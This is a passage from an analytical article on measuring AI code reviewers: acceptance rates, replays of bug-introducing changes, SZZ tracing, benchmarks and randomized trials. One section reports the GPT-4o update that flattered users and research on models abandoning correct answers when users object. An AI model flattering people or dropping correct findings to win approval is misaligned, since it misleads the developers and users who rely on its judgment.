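Taken literally, Google's definition would count about 60% of RovoDev's comments as effective false positives, six times the 10% limit. Getting an AI reviewer below that limit by filtering alone would probably mean discarding most of its comments, so better explanations and more accurate drafts matter more for these tools than they did for fixed rules.

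### The same reports at a different time

Developers' reactions also depend on when they see a report. Sadowski and colleagues surveyed Google developers about errors that the company was about to block automatically. Developers whose program had failed to build because of an error were twice as likely to call it a significant bug as those who had received a correction to code they had already submitted.

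When Facebook's engineers gave developers a list of problems that an analysis had found in existing code, the developers fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis posted its findings on new changes during review, developers fixed most of them. The analysis was no more accurate during review, but the developers were already working on the code and still remembered it.

A large change in the acceptance rate can therefore be unrelated to whether the reports are correct. A toolmaker can also raise acceptance without dropping any bug reports. TechBeacon describes how both companies built analysis into review and testing, and reports that Facebook's tools detected over 40% of severe security bugs, so fitting a tool to developers' habits evidently didn't limit it to trivial findings.

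### The GPT-4o update and the dispute over preference data

The best-known case of tuning a model too far towards approval involves a general chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had produced good results, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

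OpenAI's account suggests that thumbs ratings contributed but doesn't isolate their effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that training on people's preferences is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models were trained first on large amounts of text, then on example answers to requests, and finally, in preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers.

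One of their three tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, which is similar to an AI reviewer withdrawing a correct finding when a developer disagrees.

| Model | After the first stage | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
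| Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to give way. The other two tests measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy was already present after the first two stages, and that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for it than users' preferences.

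Both accounts can be right. The three models were trained on published datasets of answer pairs, whereas OpenAI added ratings from its own users when training a finished product. A normal amount of preference training may do little harm even if relying heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does a lot. The three models are also small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones might respond differently.

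If Yang and colleagues are right, a toolmaker can't ensure that a reviewer keeps its findings when developers object just by leaving their ratings out of its training, because the underlying model may already back down too easily. Their results apply most directly to methods like Meta's, which train the model that writes the comments. Atlassian's ranker leaves the comment-writing model unchanged and selects among its drafts, so the ranker could withhold a correct warning even if that model wasn't sycophantic.

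## Replaying past changes whose bugs are now known

A company can replay old changes to estimate how many correct warnings a filter like Atlassian's holds back, which developers never see and so can't react to. It picks a bug it has fixed and traced to a particular change, restores the code to its state at the time, runs an AI reviewer on that change as if it were new, and checks whether any comment describes the bug. Repeating this for a few hundred bugs gives an estimate of recall, which can't be calculated from acceptance rates.

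Such a replay doesn't measure what developers thought of the comments, so the double refund warning would count as a success even though Dana voted it down. A toolmaker can also replay the same changes with and without a filter and count the known bugs that the filter hides.

### Working out which change caused a bug

Projects usually record what a fix changed, but not which earlier change made it necessary. In 2005, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed a way to infer the cause from the version history, which researchers call SZZ after their initials. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe three steps:

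1. Find the fixes by matching commits to reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that a fix removed or changed, look up the commit that last wrote that line before the fix. Version-control systems keep this record, and a command such as `git blame` retrieves it.
3. Discard suspects that are unlikely to be responsible, mainly commits made after someone had already reported the bug.

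Here is how this might work for the online shop, with an invented history.

| Month | Event | Last change to the line that sends the refund |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tom writes the refund code | Tom's |
| March | Dana merges the retry change, which edits the line | Dana's |
| June | An accountant reports that some customers got two refunds | Dana's |
| July | Priya edits the line so that every attempt carries the same request number | Priya's |

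Priya's fix edits the line that sends the refund, and the version history shows that Dana's change was the last to edit that line before Priya's. Dana merged it before the accountant's report, so step 3 doesn't rule it out. To replay the change, evaluators would give the AI reviewer Dana's pull request and the code as it stood in March, then look for a comment about refunding customers twice.

SZZ assumes that the last change to a faulty line introduced the fault, but small differences in the history can make this wrong. If Tom had reformatted the line in May, SZZ would identify his harmless change as the source of the bug. If Priya had also renamed some variables in the commit that fixed the bug, SZZ would trace those lines too and wrongly identify harmless changes as faulty. And if Priya's fix had only added lines, such as a check before each retry for whether the refund had already gone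 through, SZZ would have no earlier line to trace.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) lists versions of SZZ that address some of these errors. Some ignore comments, blank lines and formatting, and others skip refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Detecting refactoring automatically requires a separate tool for each programming language, and Lyu and colleagues knew of none outside Java.

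### How often the tracing goes wrong

Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on the Linux kernel. When kernel developers fix a bug, they add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it. These lines had produced 76,046 pairs of fixes and faulty commits. All six versions had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60. This means that roughly half of the commits SZZ flagged were not ones the developers had named, and SZZ missed roughly half of those they had named.

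About 17.5% of the Linux fixes only added lines. More than 13% of the faulty commits shared no file with the later fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to adjust one of them. The fix corrected the forgotten file, which the faulty commit had not touched.

When SZZ traces a bug to the wrong change, the replay tests the reviewer on a bug that isn't there. If the tracing is right half the time, a perfect reviewer would score about 50%, and one that finds 60% of real bugs would score about 30%. These errors lower every reviewer's score, so comparing two reviewers may still be fair.

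The bugs that SZZ can't trace are more of a problem for comparisons, because they aren't a random selection. Developers probably fix a missing check by adding lines more often than they fix a wrong calculation that way. A replay based on SZZ would then underrate a reviewer that is good at noticing missing code.

Language models may improve the tracing. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that first reads the commits SZZ suggests and picks the earliest one responsible, or none. It can then run a binary search through the file's history, judging whether the bug is already present in a middle version and continuing in the half where it must have appeared. Five steps reduce 1,000 commits to about 31, which the agent then compares directly.

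To find out why a tool fails to trace a bug to the commit that introduced it, researchers need histories in which that commit is known. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) generates 279 small artificial histories and compares each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always choosing the second commit. If a tool can't beat such a rule on some kind of history, its method probably adds nothing useful there.

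The surest way to avoid errors in tracing a bug to its source is to use bugs whose cause a developer has already named. Such records are rare outside Linux. Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million commits on GitHub and ended up with 1,930 fixes in which the developer clearly identified the faulty commit. Linux developers have labelled 11,000 to 13,000 fixes this way each year since 2019.

### Useful comments and missed bugs

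The replay in *CR-Bench-v2* uses SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with the change that resolved it. The researchers had a language model discard issues that didn't look like bugs from an earlier change. They then used `git blame` to trace the edited lines and kept only the cases that traced back to a single pull request. This left 584 bugs. The researchers tested reviewers on 174 of these, from a part of SWE-bench whose issues people had checked by hand.

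That check covered the issues but not the tracing, so some of the 174 pull requests may not have caused the bugs traced to them. In one example from the paper, the bug is a faulty search for a database index, while a reviewer's comment on the traced pull request is about newer Python syntax "used throughout this PR". If that pull request mainly updated the syntax, it may have touched the faulty code without causing the bug. If a fifth of the cases were like this, a measured recall of 33% would mean about 41% on the pull requests that did cause their bugs.

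The researchers tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, and four language models. They ran each model in two set-ups, one in which it reviewed the change once and one in which it then criticised and revised its own review. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three judges.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, revised review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
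| GPT-5-mini, revised review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, one pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

A buyer who looked only at usefulness would prefer Gemini Code Assist to GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini with revision found four times as many known bugs. Reviewers A and B in the invented example show the same pattern. But this is only one case, and among the other eight systems, those with more useful comments generally found more bugs too.

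Different instructions may explain the exception. The researchers told the eight other systems to look for bugs and ignore style. Gemini Code Assist used its own undisclosed instructions, which may allow a wider range of comments.

A replay can also show whether a reviewer finds the most serious bugs. With revision, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones, while GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026, and none of the eight systems could run code, so current reviewers can probably find more than a third of the bugs.

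### Linux commits with a named culprit

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) presents an AI reviewer that reads every patch sent to the main Linux mailing list. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing. According to its documentation, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs fixed by the latest 1,000 commits with "Fixes:" tags, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The documentation for an earlier version gives the same figure, so the developers probably haven't repeated the test for each release.

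The sample was unfiltered, so it includes bugs that no reviewer could have seen from the change alone. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is only about three percentage points either way. The developers' own labels remove most of the difficulty of tracing each bug to the change that introduced it. These features make the design strong, although the result comes from the tool's makers. The result doesn't show that Sashiko is better than the systems in *CR-Bench-v2*, which reviewed different code with different models and under different rules for what counts as finding a bug.

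The sample includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, because bugs they caught before merging never needed a later fix. The documentation suggests that 53.6% is "in some sense" above human level for this reason. Suppose 100 new bugs enter review and people catch 60. Sashiko might find about 21 of the remaining 40, which is a large gain for a team that adds it to human review. But the replay doesn't show how many of the first 60 Sashiko would have found if the team had used it instead of people.

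### Replaying incidents at Kuaishou and Datadog

Companies can start from their records of serious failures instead of from ordinary bug fixes. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) uses past fault reports from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its main measure, "key bug inclusion", is the share of the faults behind those reports that the reviewer finds, which is recall for bugs that caused real trouble. The paper pairs it with a false alarm rate:

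false alarm rate = average over pull requests of (comments unrelated to the reported fault ÷ all comments)

Under this definition, a comment on anything except the reported fault is a false alarm, even if the comment is correct. Dana's pull request received one comment about double refunds and one about a variable name, so its false alarm rate would be 50%. The usefulness rate in *CR-Bench-v2* counts any valid suggestion, so the same two comments would score 100%.

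A toolmaker who tuned a reviewer on the Kuaishou measure would have no reason to add easy comments about naming, because each one would worsen the score. But correctly reporting a second bug would also worsen it. The measure suits a team that wants only warnings about serious faults, as long as someone checks some of the "false alarms" for real bugs.

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran OpenAI's Codex on each one, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). It then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than ten cases, or roughly 22% of the incidents examined, which was more than for any other tool Datadog tried.

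Those numbers imply about 50 incidents, so given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The source is also a customer story on the vendor's site, and it omits how many comments were wrong or pointless.

Datadog's question is a good one because it covers both whether a comment was correct and whether it would have persuaded anyone. But the engineers answered it knowing what had gone wrong. Dana dismissed a warning about double refunds in March, yet in July she would probably say that the same warning would have made a difference. Datadog could reduce the effect of hindsight by showing the comments to engineers who don't know which changes caused incidents, mixed with comments on changes that caused none.

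### Deciding whether a comment found the bug

In most replays, a person or program has to decide whether a comment describes the known bug. *CR-Bench-v2* uses three language models as judges, and their judgments on this were fairly consistent. For GPT-5-mini with revision, their estimates of the share of known bugs found were 28%, 36% and 37%. Their usefulness ratings for the same comments varied far more, at 42%, 79% and 98%. Gemini Code Assist's lead over GPT-5-mini on usefulness is small compared with the differences between judges, unlike its deficit on known bugs.

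People also find the task hard. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 48% to 75%. One of the model judges matched the experts' majority label on 72% of the comments. Its most common mistake was labelling a comment that had found the bug as only a valid suggestion, which would make recall look too low.

The result also depends on what a reviewer must do to get credit. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family: Opus, Sonnet and the small, cheap Haiku. They used 90 patches that AI agents wrote to resolve issues in Django, a Python web framework, rather than the changes that first caused the bugs. All 90 passed the usual tests, but stricter tests based on the official fix, followed by a recheck of every label, classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

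Each model reviewed all 90 patches at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The models could run code but could not access the internet or the official fix. They had to accept or reject each patch.

| Model | Wrong patches turned away: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches turned away (of 35): low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 2, 2, 2 |
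| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% | 2, 7, 4 |

A recall figure therefore describes a model in one configuration. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews patches this way, but the results do little to promote it, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

Across all settings, the models reviewed wrong patches 495 times. They rejected the patch in 41% of these reviews, and in 29% they both rejected it and named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. Regardless of verdict, they named that defect in 52% of the reviews, because 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch also described its defect. Those 111 reviews would count as successes in a replay scored on comments but as failures in one scored on verdicts.

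A tool like Copilot only comments by default, so the natural way to judge whether it caught the bug is to read its comments. This may give the tool too much credit, since an author could easily overlook a defect that the reviewer mentions in passing without objecting to the change.

Running code could replace some of this judging. Khan and colleagues, who surveyed 99 papers on code review, recommend that benchmarks run code more often. In the Claude experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch gave a concrete input with its result, or a command the reviewer had run. In a replay, researchers could run such an example on both the faulty code and the fixed code. If it fails on the faulty code and works on the fixed code, the reviewer has very probably found the known bug, however the review was worded.

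### Bugs that the official fix shares

Testing a comment against the fixed code assumes that the fix is right, which Shen and colleagues give a reason to doubt. In 315 reviews of correct patches, the three models they tested rejected the patch 27 times, and each rejection counts as a false alarm. The researchers then had two of those models, Opus and Sonnet, examine the claims in those 27 reviews.

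| What the reviewer objected to | Rejections |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within the issue | 1 |
| A defect that doesn't occur | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

If these classifications are right, only one of the 27 was clearly a mistake about the code. Leaving out the 18 that also apply to the official fix would reduce the false alarm rate from 8.6% to 2.9%. Rejecting the patch may still have been wrong in those cases, because repairing the defect wasn't necessarily part of the issue. But as review comments, these 18 accurately described real problems, and the scoring counts them as errors.

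No person checked the classifications, and the 27 rejections are combined from nine settings, so several may concern the same patch. The rejections are good evidence that an official fix can leave real defects behind, but they only weakly indicate how often this happens.

The answer key can also label acceptable patches as wrong. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, a language model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour checked by the failing test, so a reviewer that accepted one of them may have been right. The model judged the behaviour clearly required for only six. With the 32 excluded, the evidence that high effort catches more wrong patches than low effort no longer meets the study's chosen threshold, partly because so few patches remain.

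A bug fix is good evidence that a particular defect existed, but it doesn't show that the rest of the code was sound or that every detail of the repair was necessary. A replay can allow for this by treating the tool's comments about anything other than the known bug as unresolved and having people check a sample of them.

### Fixes that the model may remember

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so the fixes may be in a model's training data. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving Opus only the text of each issue and asking it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't already appear in the issue. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced all of those lines.

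Remembering the fix didn't seem to help Opus as a reviewer. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered, and 27% of the wrong patches for other issues. The researchers suggest that a model may approve a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers, without checking it properly. It's also possible that those issues were harder.

Memory would probably help more in a replay of the original faulty change, because a model that remembers the fix also knows which line was wrong. *CR-Bench-v2* acknowledges that this could inflate its results. The safest bugs for a replay are those fixed after the model's training ended. The date of the faulty change matters less, since an old change is still a fair test if nobody had discovered its bug when the model was trained. A test on the latest Linux fixes therefore has an advantage if the model was trained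 before them. Datadog's incidents are also safer, because its code and incident records are presumably mostly private.

### Undiscovered bugs and unconvinced authors

A replay can include only bugs that somebody found and fixed. Customers who receive a refund twice have little reason to complain, so if the accountant hadn't noticed, Dana's change would not have entered the test, and a reviewer would have got no credit for the warning. Replays probably overrepresent bugs that cause crashes and underrepresent those that quietly produce wrong numbers.

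Every change in a replay of this kind also contains a known bug, while far fewer changes in ordinary work do. That difference affects what share of a reviewer's rejections are false alarms. At medium effort, Opus rejected 53% of the wrong patches and about 6% of the correct ones. If one patch in six were wrong, about 65% of its rejections would be right. If only one in 50 were wrong, about 16% would be right, even with the same error rates. To estimate the burden of false alarms, a toolmaker has to add ordinary changes in realistic proportions, though some of those will contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

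And a replay can't show that the author would have listened. As a rough guide:

share of escaped defects prevented = share found in replay × share of correct warnings that authors act on

If a tool finds a third of the known bugs and developers act on 40% of its correct warnings, it would prevent about 13% of those bugs. The 40% figure has to come from live use, so acceptance data is still useful here, especially if the tool's maker measures it separately for confirmed bug reports. The 13% estimate may be too high, because bugs that got past a human reviewer are often subtle, and developers may be harder to convince about them than about the average bug.

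### Recording comments without posting them

Shadow running applies the same idea to new changes. The AI reviewer reads each pull request as it arrives, but the team stores its comments where neither the author nor the human reviewer can see them. Months later, the team traces newly fixed bugs to the changes that caused them and checks the stored comments for warnings about those bugs.

If Dana's team had done this in March, the double refund warning would have stayed in a file until Priya fixed the bug in July. The team would then have counted the warning as correct without arguing about it.

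Running the model on new pull requests without posting its comments avoids some of the weaknesses of a replay. The model's training data can't include a fix that nobody has written yet. Its input includes the description, the linked task and the surrounding code exactly as they are at the time, which a team may struggle to reconstruct years later. Because the model runs on every pull request, the team also learns how many comments it would post on ordinary changes.

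Several versions of a tool can run side by side this way, but the bug counts may be small. Suppose the team eventually traces 50 bugs to the pull requests from the trial. One version had warned about 20 of them and the other about 12, with eight in common. The first version therefore caught 12 bugs that the second missed, and the second caught four that the first missed. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

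The main drawback of shadow running is delay, because a bug that takes a year to surface can't be counted until then. A team can shorten the wait by replaying old changes first and shadow running only the versions that do well. Undiscovered bugs and mistakes in tracing bugs to the changes that caused them affect both methods equally. Neither method can measure whether a comment would have convinced a developer, because no developer reads the comments.

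If a team stores a correct report of a security hole and lets the code go live, it harms its users for the sake of a measurement. To avoid this, it could ask one engineer to read the most serious stored comments before each merge and pass on any that are right. Those bugs would not appear among the later fixes, so the team would have to add them to the tool's successes by hand.

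## Reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents after merge

Replays and shadow running leave out the developer's response to a comment. To include it, a team can let the AI reviewer comment as usual and count the reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents (failures serious enough for the company to record and investigate) after merge. These events are much closer to the harm that review should prevent than edited lines or closed threads are. But they are rare and slow to appear, and many things besides the reviewer affect them.

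### Follow-up fixes at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the goal and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The share that received any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review had risen from about 19% to 84%.

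To test whether looser review had let more faulty AI-written code through, the researchers looked at each pull request merged after the goal was announced and checked whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size.

| What the author opened within seven days | Base rate | Difference for AI-labelled pull requests |
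|---|---|---|
| A bug fix | 45.5% | +5.3 points |
| A new feature | 58.0% | +4.8 points |

Most of the 5.3-point rise in the first row probably came from developers being busy, rather than from AI-written code having more bugs. A developer in a busy week opens more pull requests of every kind, including fixes for unrelated bugs. The researchers therefore also counted new features as a placebo outcome, since busyness should increase their number but a bug in the earlier pull request should not. The number of new features rose almost as much as the number of fixes.

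He and colleagues estimate the excess specific to fixes at 0.3 points within seven days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points within 14 days (p = 0.63). Simple subtraction gives 0.5 points for the seven-day figure, and the difference presumably comes from other adjustments in their model.

The placebo also helps account for another bias. The researchers identified fixes and features mainly from titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. The researchers could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests but only 63% of the others. Developers who use AI for one pull request probably use it for the next, which would inflate the counts of both fixes and features.

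The result does not rule out a real problem. The p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the true excess could be as high as 2.4 points. Nearly half of all pull requests are followed by a fix anyway, and extra bugs in those pull requests would not raise the count. An excess of 2.4 points could therefore mean that about 4% of AI-labelled pull requests needed an additional fix.

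The measure would also miss the double-refund bug, which Dana merged in March and Priya fixed in July, because the fix came from a different author and arrived months too late to count. He and colleagues call their result suggestive. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

The study sorts pull requests by how developers wrote them, so it doesn't test the company's AI reviewers, but a toolmaker could use its method to test a review tool. The toolmaker could compare pull requests reviewed by two versions of the tool, count later fixes and later features for each, and check whether the number of fixes differs between versions in a way that the number of features doesn't.

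### Meta's automatically approved changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes merge without waiting for a human reviewer. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The revert rate for RADAR's changes was one third of the rate for all other changes at Meta, and the incident rate was one fiftieth.

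Those ratios would be remarkable if RADAR and human reviewers had handled similar changes, but RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. Most have to pass several checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code. One class of automated source, a set of instructions for Meta's code-editing agent, must also have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have a low revert rate.
2. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For trusted automated sources, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%.
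3. A language model reads the change. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit belongs to a safe category, such as formatting, documentation or the removal of unused code.

Some rule-based rewrites skip the language model altogether, because engineers have approved the rule in advance.

The risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes caused 500 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 300 of them, a rate of 3%, and the other 90,000 would cause 200, a rate of 0.22%. The flagged changes would have more than 13 times the incident rate of the others before any review took place. Stricter thresholds and the other exclusions would widen the gap.

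None of the paper's comparisons of reverts or incidents allows for this.

| Comparison | Outcomes | Allowance for differences in risk |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR's changes and all other changes | Reverts, incidents | None; a test of whether chance could explain the difference |
| Before and after Meta relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% | Approvals, reverts, incidents | None; no statistical test |
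| RADAR's changes and human-reviewed changes | Time to close, time in review | Some, but the authors don't publish the full model |

The paper gives one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,000 changes, with no separate figures for before and after the threshold was relaxed. Its conclusion that relaxing the threshold didn't reduce safety therefore has little support. Only the speed comparison was designed to adjust for other differences, and it doesn't measure defects. Its main result, a reduction of "over 330%" in time to close, is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The figure presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

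According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This check is more relevant because it addresses whether human review would have done better on the same changes, although it is an opinion formed after the incidents.

RADAR's record is still useful to Meta, because a company deciding whether to let routine changes merge without a human reviewer mainly needs to know how often those changes cause trouble. To learn how much the AI review itself contributes, Meta could take changes that pass every check and send a random half to human reviewers as well. It could also compare changes just inside and just outside the risk threshold, which are almost equally risky but are handled differently.

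### How many changes a trial needs

Rare outcomes require very large trials. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

number per group ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The table applies the formula to four outcomes. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports the 0.17% revert rate for ordinary changes at Meta, and the other starting rates are illustrative.

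| What the trial counts | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted comments | 38% to 41% | 4,200 comments |
| Changes that later need a bug fix | 5% to 4% | 6,700 changes |
| Changes that cause an incident | 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 changes |
| Changes that someone reverts | 0.17% to 0.136% | 207,000 changes |

The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. At 2.1 comments per pull request, Atlassian's average, it could finish the acceptance trial in under three weeks, while the incident trial would take 20 months. The acceptance trial would need somewhat more data than this, because the formula assumes that comments are independent, and comments on the same pull request usually aren't.

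A trial may need more than 70,000 changes per group, because code review can't prevent every incident. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* attributes 30% of Kuaishou's most severe incidents in 2022 to preventable low-level faults. If that share held for all incidents, a review tool would have to prevent two thirds of the preventable ones to lower the incident rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the tool instead found a third of the preventable faults and developers acted on 40% of its warnings, the rate would fall only to 0.48%, and a trial would need about 1.9 million changes per group to detect the difference.

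Restricting the trial to risky changes would leave investigators far fewer changes to follow up, but the trial would take longer. In Meta's example, the riskiest tenth of changes cause incidents 3% of the time, and detecting a fall to 2.4% takes about 11,500 changes in each of two groups. The company would have to produce 230,000 changes to get those 23,000 risky ones, compared with 140,000 for a trial that includes every change.

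Counting ordinary bug fixes is the most practical way to get more events. However, it also leads to more tracing errors, because SZZ and similar methods often identify the wrong change as the source of a bug.

### Finding the change responsible

Incidents are easier to attribute than ordinary bugs because somebody investigates them, but investigators still have to choose among recent changes, which Adams and colleagues note is difficult when several merge close together. Some failures also happen only when two causes combine. If the payment company had stopped discarding duplicate requests a month after Dana's change, an investigator could reasonably blame either change.

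Reverts are easier to trace because they normally identify the change they undo. But engineers sometimes revert a sound change as a precaution while they look for the cause of a failure, and they often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* describes a trial at Meta in which engineers checked their own AI-generated changes with AI help and could then merge them without waiting for a colleague. Investigators attributed no defects to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, nearly twice the usual 0.17%. The extra reverts may have been precautionary, or some defects may not have been traced to the changes that caused them.

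The higher revert rate may also be due to chance. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would take about 6,500 self-reviewed changes, even with a very large comparison group, and only 78 developers a week were completing the self-check by late spring. The teams had also volunteered, so their changes may have differed from the usual ones in other ways. The authors call the higher revert rate acceptable for an early-access system, but they also conclude that developers can review their own AI-generated changes "without sacrificing quality", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

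Researchers who use public data may not know which changes involved AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by the coding agent Claude Code. Searching for its account name, a common method, would have found only 3.3% of them. A study that relied on the account name would put most of the agent's work in the comparison group, which would tend to hide any difference in bugs. A developer can also run an AI review privately before opening the pull request and leave no trace of it.

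Counting only failures in the first 30 days after merge also biases the comparison, because it favours a reviewer that is good at preventing crashes over one that catches bugs that surface later, such as the double refund. For a fair comparison, the team has to follow every change for the same length of time and assign each bug to the month it was merged rather than the month it was noticed.

Many failures are never recorded as incidents, because someone fixes them quietly or nobody notices. If investigators miss half the incidents in both groups, the comparison stays fair, but the trial needs about twice as many code changes to detect the same effect. Unequal reporting is worse because it biases the comparison. For example, a team that is enthusiastic about its new AI reviewer might look harder for bugs and so appear to have more of them.

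### How incident counts can mislead when they become targets

Goodhart's law applies to incident counts too. An engineer can record a failure as less serious than it was, or blame it on an outside supplier. If managers punish teams for incidents, the teams will probably report fewer of them. RADAR's rules create a mild incentive of this kind. A source that causes one incident loses automatic approval for 60 days, so its owners benefit if investigators blame something else.

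Dividing by the number of pull requests is another weakness of these measures. A team that splits its work into smaller pull requests, even with no intent to mislead, will have fewer incidents per pull request when customers suffer just as many failures. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 80% more pull requests than before and 40% more reverts, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth.

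A team should report total incidents per month as well as incidents per change, and measure severity by something hard to relabel, such as money lost or customers affected. Whoever decides which change caused an incident should not know which version of the tool reviewed it.

Incident counts are harder to game than acceptance rates. A tool can raise its acceptance rate by dropping the comments developers dispute, but that doesn't prevent incidents such as customers complaining about a second refund.

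### A randomised rollout

Random assignment deals with the main weakness of RADAR's comparison, because chance decides which changes get which treatment. To find out whether tuning a reviewer for approval lets more bugs through, a company could run a trial like this:

1. Prepare two versions of the reviewer that differ only in whether a filter removes comments that developers would probably reject.
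2. Start every team on one version and move teams to the other in random order, perhaps ten a month. In any month, some teams have switched and others haven't, so a new coding tool or a holiday affects both groups.
3. Decide in advance which events count and how long to follow each change.
4. Include every merged change, even those on which the reviewer posted nothing. Leaving them out would let the tool's own choices shape the comparison, as in Atlassian's comparison of merge times.
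5. Have people who don't know the version trace incidents and bug fixes to the changes that caused them.
6. Count new features as well as fixes, to catch differences in how busy the teams were.

The company could instead randomize individual pull requests, which would give more precise results for the same number of changes. But Tom would then review some changes with the filter on and others with it off, and any habit he picked up from one version would affect his work under the other. If noisy comments lead him to skim, that should count as an effect of the noisy version.

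Assigning whole teams has a cost, because changes from the same team resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (changes per team − 1) × correlation within teams

With 1,000 changes per team, a correlation of only 0.001 between outcomes within a team doubles the sample needed. Comparing each team with its own earlier record offsets some of that increase.

Testing the filter also makes more sense than testing a particular model. Most language models will be replaced before a 20-month trial ends, but toolmakers will still have to decide how much to filter. The company should also agree in advance on when to stop the trial early if one version is clearly worse.

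### The closest published trials

No published study appears to have randomised an AI reviewer and then counted escaped defects. Several come close in one respect or another.

Companies can run controlled tests of AI reviewers. Atlassian's *improving code reviewer with pr context* describes one that covered 15,616 runs of its reviewer in one week of March 2026. When the reviewer had extra context about the change and earlier comments on it, the resolution rate was 41.90%, compared with 31.92% in the control group. Resolved comments per run also rose, from about 0.73 to 0.88, so the higher rate didn't come just from posting fewer comments.

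The comparison may be weaker than it looks. The control group had 7,777 runs, almost exactly half the total, and the group with both kinds of context had only 875. Atlassian seems to have split the other half according to which context was available. If so, the 875 runs were on pull requests that already had comments, while the control group included many without any.

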